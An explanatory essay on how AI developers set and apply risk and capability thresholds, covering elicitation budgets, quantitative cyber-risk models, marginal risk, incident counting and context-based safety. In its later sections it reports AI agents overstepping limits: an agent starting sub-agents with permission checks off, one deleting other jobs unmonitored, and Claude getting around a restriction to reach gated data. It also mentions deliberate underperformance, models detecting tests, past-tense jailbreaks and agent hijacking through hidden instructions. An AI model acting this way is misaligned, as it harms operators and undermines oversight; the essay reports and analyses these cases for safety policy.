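The 0.1% figure also reflects existing defences, such as police work and suppliers who refuse suspicious orders. A model that raised the chance of success by half would add about two points if these defences weakened and each group's unaided chance doubled, but only about half a point if they improved and the unaided chance halved. The threshold could therefore become too lax or too strict without any change in the model.

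A company can guard against this by writing down the assumptions and recalculating the threshold when they change. Goemans and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for revising a safety case when the threat landscape changes. Koessler and colleagues go further and advise using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

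Another problem is that an incomplete threat model can let total risk exceed the limit without the AI crossing any threshold. Suppose the AI stays just below the threshold for the laboratory step but also helps groups steal a finished weapon, which adds another half a point of risk and takes the total over the limit. If several routes share one limit, each needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone. Koessler and colleagues recount that US regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

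A combined limit still cannot cover a route that is missing from the model. Developers may miss some routes because governments keep certain attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. Clymer and colleagues require the people searching for dangerous routes to be about as good at it as the real attackers. A developer would have trouble proving that its searchers are this good, especially compared with attackers it has never encountered.

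### How hard testers have to try

The last row of the table shows the possible effect of poor elicitation. Testers might find that the model raises the laboratory pass rate to 15%, while determined attackers with better tools reach 30%. That error adds as much risk as doubling the number of groups.

Testers can get better performance from a model by improving prompts, adding tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, or having copies of the model criticise one another, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The gains can be comparable to training the model with five to twenty times as much compute.

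Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers try about as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as a motivated bad actor would. It acknowledges that this effort has no clear stopping point, since a model's performance can always be improved further. If someone finds a better technique after release, the developer may discover that it released the model without sufficient safeguards. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

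The budget for a test can greatly change the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, measured budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a threshold. At the larger budget, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a test with a smaller budget can miss capabilities that many criminals could afford to use.

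Later results in AISI's *More compute, more capability* show the same problem with a different measure. AISI measured cyber tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimated the task length at which a leading model would succeed 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about two hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If a company had set its threshold at eight hours, the same model would have been below it on the smaller budget and above it on the larger one. On a set of healthcare questions, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an AI can check its own work, for example by running code. This makes underestimating capability a bigger worry for hacking than for laboratory work, where feedback is slower.

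How much elicitation is enough also depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept a modest effort when the threat is an unskilled person, but want the best available methods when it is a sophisticated group. Even those methods may not match what a state could achieve by training the model on a private collection of software flaws. Jackson and colleagues say many companies do not make clear whether their thresholds assume a novice or an expert, and warn that tests without expert attackers can underestimate the risk. All of this assumes that the model does not deliberately underperform.

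Since testers cannot be sure they have found a model's full ability, the usual remedy is to set the threshold lower. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of a dangerous task. If a model can do only the easy version, the difference in difficulty is a margin of safety against later improvements. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, would replace broad capability thresholds with a standard list of the component skills that come before a dangerous ability. This would give earlier warning and leave less room for dispute over phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance". Both proposals would cause more false alarms, because many models with the component skills would never combine them into an attack.

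### The gap between tests and the real world

Even with good elicitation, a test may not resemble the real task. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three reasons, some of which count more than others against capability thresholds.

Some tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can sometimes find the right answer through a shortcut. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold without having the dangerous skill.

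Test scores are also a poor guide to how a model will behave with real users. In one study, models trained to sound warm scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, but made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. This is a serious problem for anyone claiming that a product is safe, but it matters less for a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do at its best rather than how it usually behaves.

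The third reason is that testers cannot foresee every use or failure. Researchers got around safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. That was a failure of safeguards, which a capability threshold leaves out. But testers' limited foresight also undermines the inability argument, which assumes that the developer has found every route to the harm.

Bengio and colleagues say that tests often seem to overstate how useful AI is in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. For the inability argument, this is the safer error, since a model that fails a simplified exercise will probably fail the harder real task too. Small budgets and weak elicitation cause the more dangerous error of missing an ability that attackers could bring out. Failure in a well-resourced test is therefore fairly good evidence that a model cannot help with that task, while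 success is weaker evidence that anyone could use the model to cause harm.

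## Can the harm itself be estimated or counted?

To apply an effects-based threshold, someone must predict the harm a system will cause or count the harm it has already caused. Both are difficult for the rare disasters that safety frameworks mainly address.

### Writing a limit on risk

A risk threshold can limit expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. It can also limit the probability of harm above a given severity, for example by requiring that the chance of an attack killing more than 50 people stay below 1 in 1,000 per year. The choice matters because a guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected harm, yet a government might accept the first in exchange for a useful technology and refuse the second.

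The threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a University of California, Berkeley report by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), says evaluators measuring uplift can compare the limit with either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the limit is $1 billion a year and the average estimate is $600 million, with a confidence interval from $100 million to $4 billion. The system passes if evaluators use the average but fails if they use the upper end. When the interval overlaps the limit, Raman and colleagues recommend more research with a larger sample.

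Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have long records of failures. Nuclear regulators had a harder problem because reactor meltdowns are so rare. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of reactor safety to use probabilities. The method breaks an accident into smaller events that happen often enough to measure. For example, a reactor might lose outside power once every ten years, its backup generators might fail to start one time in 100, and operators might then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. Multiplying these rates gives one accident every 10,000 years, the benchmark the commission later set for core damage.

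Critics attacked WASH-1400, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most of the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events.

AI analysts can borrow the method, but they lack most of the data. Criminals behave less consistently than pumps, which work much the same way in every power station, because criminals pick the weakest target and change tactics when defences improve. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says that the nuclear commission also uses expert judgement, and that early AI risk models will probably depend on it heavily. Some risks are even harder to estimate, such as loss of control over an AI system, for which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says there is no relevant historical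 data.

### From test scores to dollars

The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that rated companies' frameworks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. Each model multiplies four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In an invented example, 10 attackers each make 200 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $100 million a year.

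After choosing the scenarios, the researchers broke each one into these factors and estimated them for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of completing each step an attack requires. As indicators of AI capability, they chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated what each factor would become if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, the researchers used a computer to repeatedly draw values from the experts' ranges and multiply them, which produced a spread of possible annual losses.

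The expert stage was slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level, then revised the answers after a group discussion. A full set would have been 50 estimates per expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

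Modeled losses were higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. They were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. In some scenarios, AI increased losses mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making each attempt more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Expected losses fell in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought current AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which included a small chance of very large losses. Leaving out those extreme values lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

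For the scenario that both people and Claude estimated, the probabilities from Claude's simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates also allowed for a few extremely large losses, which pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A system could therefore exceed a limit on average losses even if its typical outcome was well below that limit.

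Multiplying uncertain numbers always causes some of this trouble. If each of four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about nine in either direction. If all four are three times too high, or all four are three times too low, the product is off by a factor of 81.

Murray and colleagues therefore advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They argue that publishing the figures is still useful because experts can see exactly where they disagree. Two people who dispute whether a model gives "meaningful" help to criminals may just be arguing about a word, but if they dispute whether it adds 10 attackers or 100, researchers know what to investigate.

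A more basic objection is that the SaferAI models leave out people's reactions. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will join in and their victims will spend more on security, but the models treat the factors as largely independent and hold defences constant. Asking experts directly for the total damage would let them take such reactions into account, but would make it harder to see why their answers differed.

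### When a rough estimate is good enough

A very uncertain estimate can still settle a decision if the whole range falls on one side of the limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to compare ways of releasing an AI with strong hacking abilities. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On its central assumptions, a company that wants to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if anyone could pay to use the AI.

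This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. Even at the low end of the range for cybercrime costs, $100 billion, the figure would be about $13 billion, still far over the $1 billion limit. Whether a release to vetted customers would exceed the limit depends on how well the vetting works. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves. They took the limit from laws about single incidents, but their estimate covers a whole year of attacks.

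They tried the same approach on biological weapons and found too little evidence to support any number. Even for cyberattacks, they did not tie their proposed trigger to the dollar estimate. The lowest trigger is a capability threshold that applies when a model first completes a full simulated attack on a test network. The harm estimate helps explain why that ability matters and helps determine how tightly to restrict access.

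The Centre for the Governance of AI studied a narrower danger in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, malicious programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of code that the most destructive worms need. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would best reduce the risk.

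### The Berkeley numbers

Raman and colleagues propose limits that evaluators can use without a full estimate of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would call the risk intolerable if a model raised an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. They set the same 25-point limit for improvements in the accuracy or completeness of attack plans. If a test compares people with experts, the limit is half the gap between novices and experts, as long as that is at least 10 points.

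They also propose a limit for models that might deceive their evaluators. A model would cross it by correctly identifying whether it is in a test or in real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are less confident in this number because a model could hide its awareness by answering at random.

Although the report is about intolerable risk, these thresholds are closer to capability thresholds because they leave out how many attackers there are and how many people an attack would kill. The previous section's invented example shows how much the number of attackers matters. It had 20 groups, of which 10% could complete a laboratory step and 1% of those could complete the rest of the attack. Raising the pass rate on the laboratory step by 25 percentage points, from 10% to 35%, would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from about 2% to 7%. With 200 groups,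 the same increase would raise that chance from about 18% to 50%.

Raman and colleagues know their numbers are approximate. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set low enough to leave a margin of safety, because reliable estimates could come only after a disaster.

### Added risk and total risk

A prediction of harm also needs a comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology. The paper examines claims that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would help people commit cyberattacks or build biological weapons. If a search engine already gives a criminal the same help, showing that a model can give it too is weak evidence that releasing the model makes anyone less safe.

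*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk that exists without open models, and assesses existing defences. The analyst then shows what the open model adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. For phishing, this would mean asking how many people already fall for scams, how many messages email filters catch, how much an open model would improve the messages, and whether the filters could adapt.

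Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research and found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. The studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions. This finding applied to the evidence in early 2024, when models were much weaker, and did not show that the risk was low in every case.

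The main reply is that judging models by marginal risk allows risk creep. If each new generation of models adds 5% to the existing risk, each increase looks minor, but after 20 generations the risk is about 2.7 times as high. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and consider it especially serious for open models, which nobody can withdraw once people have copied them. They add that an existing danger does not justify creating a similar one.

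The same problem can arise between companies at a single moment. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and any one of them would be enough to raise the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 4%. Withdrawing one model would not lower that chance, because attackers could use the other nine. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero when measured against its rivals, even though together they have doubled the chance of an attack.

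This reply works better against some baselines than others. The baseline in the framework's second step is the risk without open models, which doesn't rise each time someone releases another open model but can still rise as closed models improve. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one company deciding whether withholding a model would make any difference. A government that regulates all ten companies can change the total risk, so it needs to know the absolute risk as well.

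### Counting harm after it happens

An incident trigger works only if somebody notices the harm, reports it and connects it to an AI system. A company can see what its users ask a model to do, but usually can't see what they do with the answers. The victim of an attack sees the damage but may never learn which tools the attacker used. When criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company sees the requests.

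Much harm also goes unreported. Anterola and colleagues contrast the $500 billion estimate for cybercrime with the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. Most reports to the FBI come from Americans, so under-reporting explains only part of the gap, but a trigger based on reported losses would still miss a great deal of harm.

Even a well-documented attack doesn't show how much harm the AI added. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for changes in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. Even when investigators can count the harm an attack caused, they have to estimate what the same criminals would have managed without AI.

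Counts can also include too much. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about a company publishing its own risk assessment. A trigger based on the number of entries would partly measure publicity, and it could penalise companies for disclosing their concerns.

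A threshold triggered by incidents takes effect even later when those incidents are detected slowly. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three security incidents involving its models. Nobody had noticed the earliest one for about three months. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether the company could confirm that there had been no others.

### Why a clean record proves little

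If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). At a rate of 0.6 a year, or three every five years, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is e^(−3), or about 5%. Five years without one therefore rule out only rates above 0.6 a year, at 95% confidence. If each catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, that record is still compatible with an average of 6,000 deaths a year.

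The table shows how long a clean record has to be to rule out lower rates.

| Years without an event | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 a year |
| 30 | 1 in 10 years |
| 300 | 1 in 100 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 years |

Industries with many similar machines can build up experience faster. For example, 400 reactors running side by side accumulate 30,000 reactor-years in 75 years. But AI companies replace their models within months, so a clean record mostly describes systems that people no longer use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that exposure is also growing as models improve and more people adopt them, which makes quiet early years a poor guide to later ones.

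A record with no catastrophes is evidence against extreme predictions. If the true rate were two catastrophes a year, the probability of five years without one would be only about 1 in 20,000. The record is much less useful for judging the rates that policymakers argue about. Five years without a catastrophe have a 95% probability if the true rate is one per century and a 61% probability if it is one per decade, so they barely favour one rate over the other.

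Biologists have faced the same difficulty without AI. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, but other experts strongly disputed the assumptions behind both figures. Near misses can help because they happen more often than disasters, but analysts still have to judge how many would have become disasters with slightly worse luck.

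### Frequent and reversible harms

Observation works much better for harms that happen often. Suppose an AI customer-service system makes about 1,000 wrong charges a month. Chance alone would typically move that count by around 32. If an update raised the error rate by 10%, it would add about 100 wrong charges a month, and the company would probably notice within a month or two. It could then undo the update and refund the customers. A threshold on observed errors would be better here than a test of general ability, because it would be based on how the product performs with real users.

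This approach can also work for discrimination. Raman and colleagues recommend regular audits that compare outcomes between demographic groups, such as how often a system approves their loans. They consider a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.2 typically a sign of a small disparity, provided the auditors also check people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. A lender can reconsider a wrongly rejected application, but some consequences, such as losing a house, may be permanent.

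Misuse is also common enough to count. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But if that number doubled the next year, it could mean more crime, more customers or better detection. A company that used such counts as a trigger would have to track how much effort it put into detection.

### How Anthropic states its overall risk

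Anthropic's Risk Reports combine prediction with observation and give their overall ratings in words. A trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible".

On its own, a word like "low" could mean a chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000. A regulator can't compare it with a numerical limit or with another company's "low". Outsiders can't check, years later, whether risks rated low came true about as often as they should have. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that simplified scores can close off discussion too early. Giving a numerical range and the assumptions behind it would reduce both problems.

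In its second report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but it is reasonable to revise a prediction in response to near misses. Without numbers, it is hard to tell how much the incidents changed the prediction.

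Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best tests had become too easy to measure further progress. This part of the assessment does have a numerical reference point, because Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

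The quality of the argument for a risk rating matters as much as the rating. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, argued in its section on automated research that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Anthropic itself later took a worse view of another February rating, the one for known chemical and biological weapons. It had discovered that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The rating had depended on a safeguard that was partly switched off, so it would have been too optimistic even if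 Anthropic had measured the models' abilities perfectly.

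## Does danger lie in the model or in how it is used?

The models that Anthropic's contractors used had the same abilities with the filters on or off, but the filters changed what people could do with those abilities. On the context-based view, whether an AI system is dangerous depends on facts like this, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

Engineers in older industries already judge safety for the setting in which a system will be used. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI is typically about "upstream" safety, meaning what a model might do in general, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

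### The argument that safety is not a property of models

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it.

One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the criminal never has to show the model. The same email from a real project manager would be harmless. A model that refused to write such messages would have to refuse ordinary office email too.

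Disinformation works similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading framing afterwards. In biology, most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work, so a model that refused to answer them all would be useless to biologists.

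The exceptions are outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included non-consensual sexual images of adults too, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented.

They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the point of attack. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of an account's past requests, which reveal much more about the user's intentions than a single request does.

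This is a strong argument against relying on a model to refuse every harmful request, because refusals have to separate good users from bad ones, but it is weaker against capability thresholds, which only require testers to find out what the worst user could do. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to do this, because they say defenders need early warning if AI becomes able to automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering information on social media to hiding the evidence. A capability threshold is one way to decide when to give that warning. Their case also doesn't weaken the inability argument, because a model that can't help with a task can't help any user with it.

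Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Developers use both kinds. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists two safeguards that act on the model (removing dangerous material from the training data and further training afterwards) and two that act on the deployment (monitoring and access control).

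### Testing people as well as models

If context matters, evaluators need some way to measure it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose testing at three layers. The paper, from Google DeepMind, uses misinformation as an example:

- **Capability:** How often does the system produce false statements?
- **Human interaction:** Do people believe them? This can depend on who is reading, whether a label identifies the text as AI-generated, and even the format, since people in one set of experiments believed fabricated video more readily than text.
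- **Systemic impact:** Do the falsehoods damage public knowledge or trust in the media? This depends partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people trust.

The third layer can reveal effects too small to see in individual conversations. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of one user in 1,000. A study of 200 people would probably miss this, but among 50 million users it would mean 50,000 changed votes.

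Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. This is probably partly because some effects on society appear only once many people use the system. Until then, evaluators must rely on forecasts or experience with similar technologies. A threshold based on systemic impact would therefore have much the same problems as other effects-based thresholds.

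The second layer is easier to study in advance. In *Safe for Whom*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of ordinary advice. They put 48 questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile.

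Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When o3 rated the same answers for highly vulnerable users, the score fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6. For moderately vulnerable users, the score for health advice fell by about a point and the score for financial advice hardly changed. A single average score would have hidden the risk to the most vulnerable users.

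Giving the chatbot personal details about the user did not fully solve this. The researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. They chose the facts by asking regular chatbot users what they would disclose and professionals what mattered most for safety, and the two lists were very similar. Even with the extra facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose only to almost 4, about a point below the score that o3 gave without a profile.

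The drop appeared for all three models and both subjects, but its exact size is uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's ratings against human experts. The study is good evidence that the same words can be safe for one person and risky for another. It is less useful for setting thresholds on weapons, where the user is the attacker and the victims are other people.

### Describing the attacker

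For weapons and cyberattacks, the most important part of the context is who is trying to cause harm. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how twelve companies' safety frameworks describe these people. The coding company Magic gave an unusually specific description of a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million to spend on computing. Other companies used phrases like "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe attackers at all.

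Zhang proposes a standard profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Evaluators would fill in the profile before testing, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial.

Evaluators would then use the profile to help decide how to run the test, because whether a model "can" do a task depends on which attacker they have in mind. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task once in every 50 attempts. An attacker who can make only five attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while one who can make 100 has about an 87% chance.

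A standard profile would spell out the kind of attacker already implicit in a capability threshold and make results from different companies easier to compare. But it would not show how many such attackers exist or how many would use AI, so evaluators could not use it to turn a capability test into an estimate of harm.

Zhang also found that major developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had published little about the attackers they worry about. These developers most need a clear profile of attackers, because they can't correct a wrong assumption after release.

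### One model in three settings

Imagine a model that is good at hacking, laboratory planning and general advice. Its developer offers it as a public chatbot with filters, uses it as an agent with credentials for the company's own computers, and publishes its weights for anyone to download.

Every request to the chatbot goes through the developer's servers, where the developer can block requests, keep records and ban accounts. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how Anthropic's systems stopped a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading immunity. A safeguard like this reduces the danger from weapons, though it may also block scientists with legitimate reasons to ask. It does less to prevent harm from bad advice, which can affect many people because so many use the chatbot.

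The agent has fewer users, and the company knows who they are, so strangers are less likely to misuse it, though someone could still hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. The agent's own actions are much more dangerous, since it can change files and run programs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

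*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave one of the company's AI agents an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs, which the same model could not have done as a chatbot without tools. The deletions alerted people to the problem. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nobody was monitoring it.

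Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions by Claude on real, outside websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Publishing the weights greatly increases the danger from deliberate misuse, because users can remove the safeguards and train the model for new purposes. But a downloaded copy doesn't come with credentials for the developer's network, so it can damage only what its new owner connects it to or what it can break into.

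| Threat | Filtered public chatbot | Agent with company credentials | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers use the model to build weapons or hack computers | Filters and bans reduce the danger | Low, unless an outsider hijacks the agent | Highest, because users can remove the safeguards |
| The AI damages its operator's systems | Low, because it can only write text | Highest | Depends on what each user connects it to |
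| Bad advice harms vulnerable people | High, because it has many users | Low | Varies with the number of users, and the developer cannot correct existing copies |

A capability test would give the same result in all three settings. A context-based threshold could require strict weapons filters on the chatbot and tight limits on the agent's permissions. For the published weights, however, the two kinds of threshold are nearly the same. Anyone might use the model for any purpose, so a careful developer has to assume the worst setting and ask what the model could do there.

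### When the setting changes

A threshold that depends on context can stop working when the context changes. A customer might approve an AI system for drafting replies and later let it send them, or connect it to a payment system. A carmaker can restrict a self-driving car to the roads it has assessed, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its customers have connected the model to.

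Even the developer can be wrong about the setting. In the three security incidents that Anthropic found in its test records, the company had deliberately switched off cyber safeguards so that testers could see the models' full abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment then gave the models internet access. A rule that allowed models without safeguards in a sealed laboratory would have permitted these tests, because people believed the laboratory was sealed.

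Theft can completely change the setting in which a model is used by turning a hosted model into a downloadable one. Anthropic's security is designed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states. The company says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers.

A competitor may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new model might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic tries to prevent this by shortening and rewriting some of the text its models produce while working. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced what a copied model learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

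Another objection is that a general-purpose model is used in too many contexts to test them all. Kempermann and colleagues tested each model on 48 questions with nine client profiles per question, or 432 combinations, and this covered only two subjects and single-question conversations. They acknowledge that testing every combination of user and situation may be impossible.

These objections rule out basing thresholds for the most dangerous abilities on context alone. If a developer relies on a safe setting and the setting changes, it may never have tested what the model can do in the new one. But the objections don't show that context is irrelevant, since a developer can test the model's abilities first and then decide which groups of users may have access to them.

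### Tiered access

Developers can put that approach into practice through tiered access, offering the same model to different groups with different safeguards. Anyone might get a version with strict filters, while a security company could get fewer restrictions after proving its identity and explaining its work. The least restricted version might be available only to a few invited partners. The developer doesn't have to assess every possible use separately, but still has to catch people who lie about their purpose.

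*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had identical weights. Fable 5 was the general release and had filters that blocked more requests. Mythos 5 was available by invitation through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. Anthropic restricted access because evaluations had found a large improvement in hacking ability. This finding about capability triggered a rule about context, under which the customer's circumstances determined which version they could use.

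Limiting access to a model can give defenders a head start, because they can use it to find and fix flaws before most attackers get equally good tools. This works less well if attackers can already download a comparable model. It also favours organisations the developer knows and trusts, so independent researchers may have trouble getting access.

Checking customers once is not enough, because a criminal can steal an approved customer's account. Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts to attack the customers who owned them. It caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time, and it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Keeping data helps with detection, but some customers had chosen Anthropic on the condition that it kept none.

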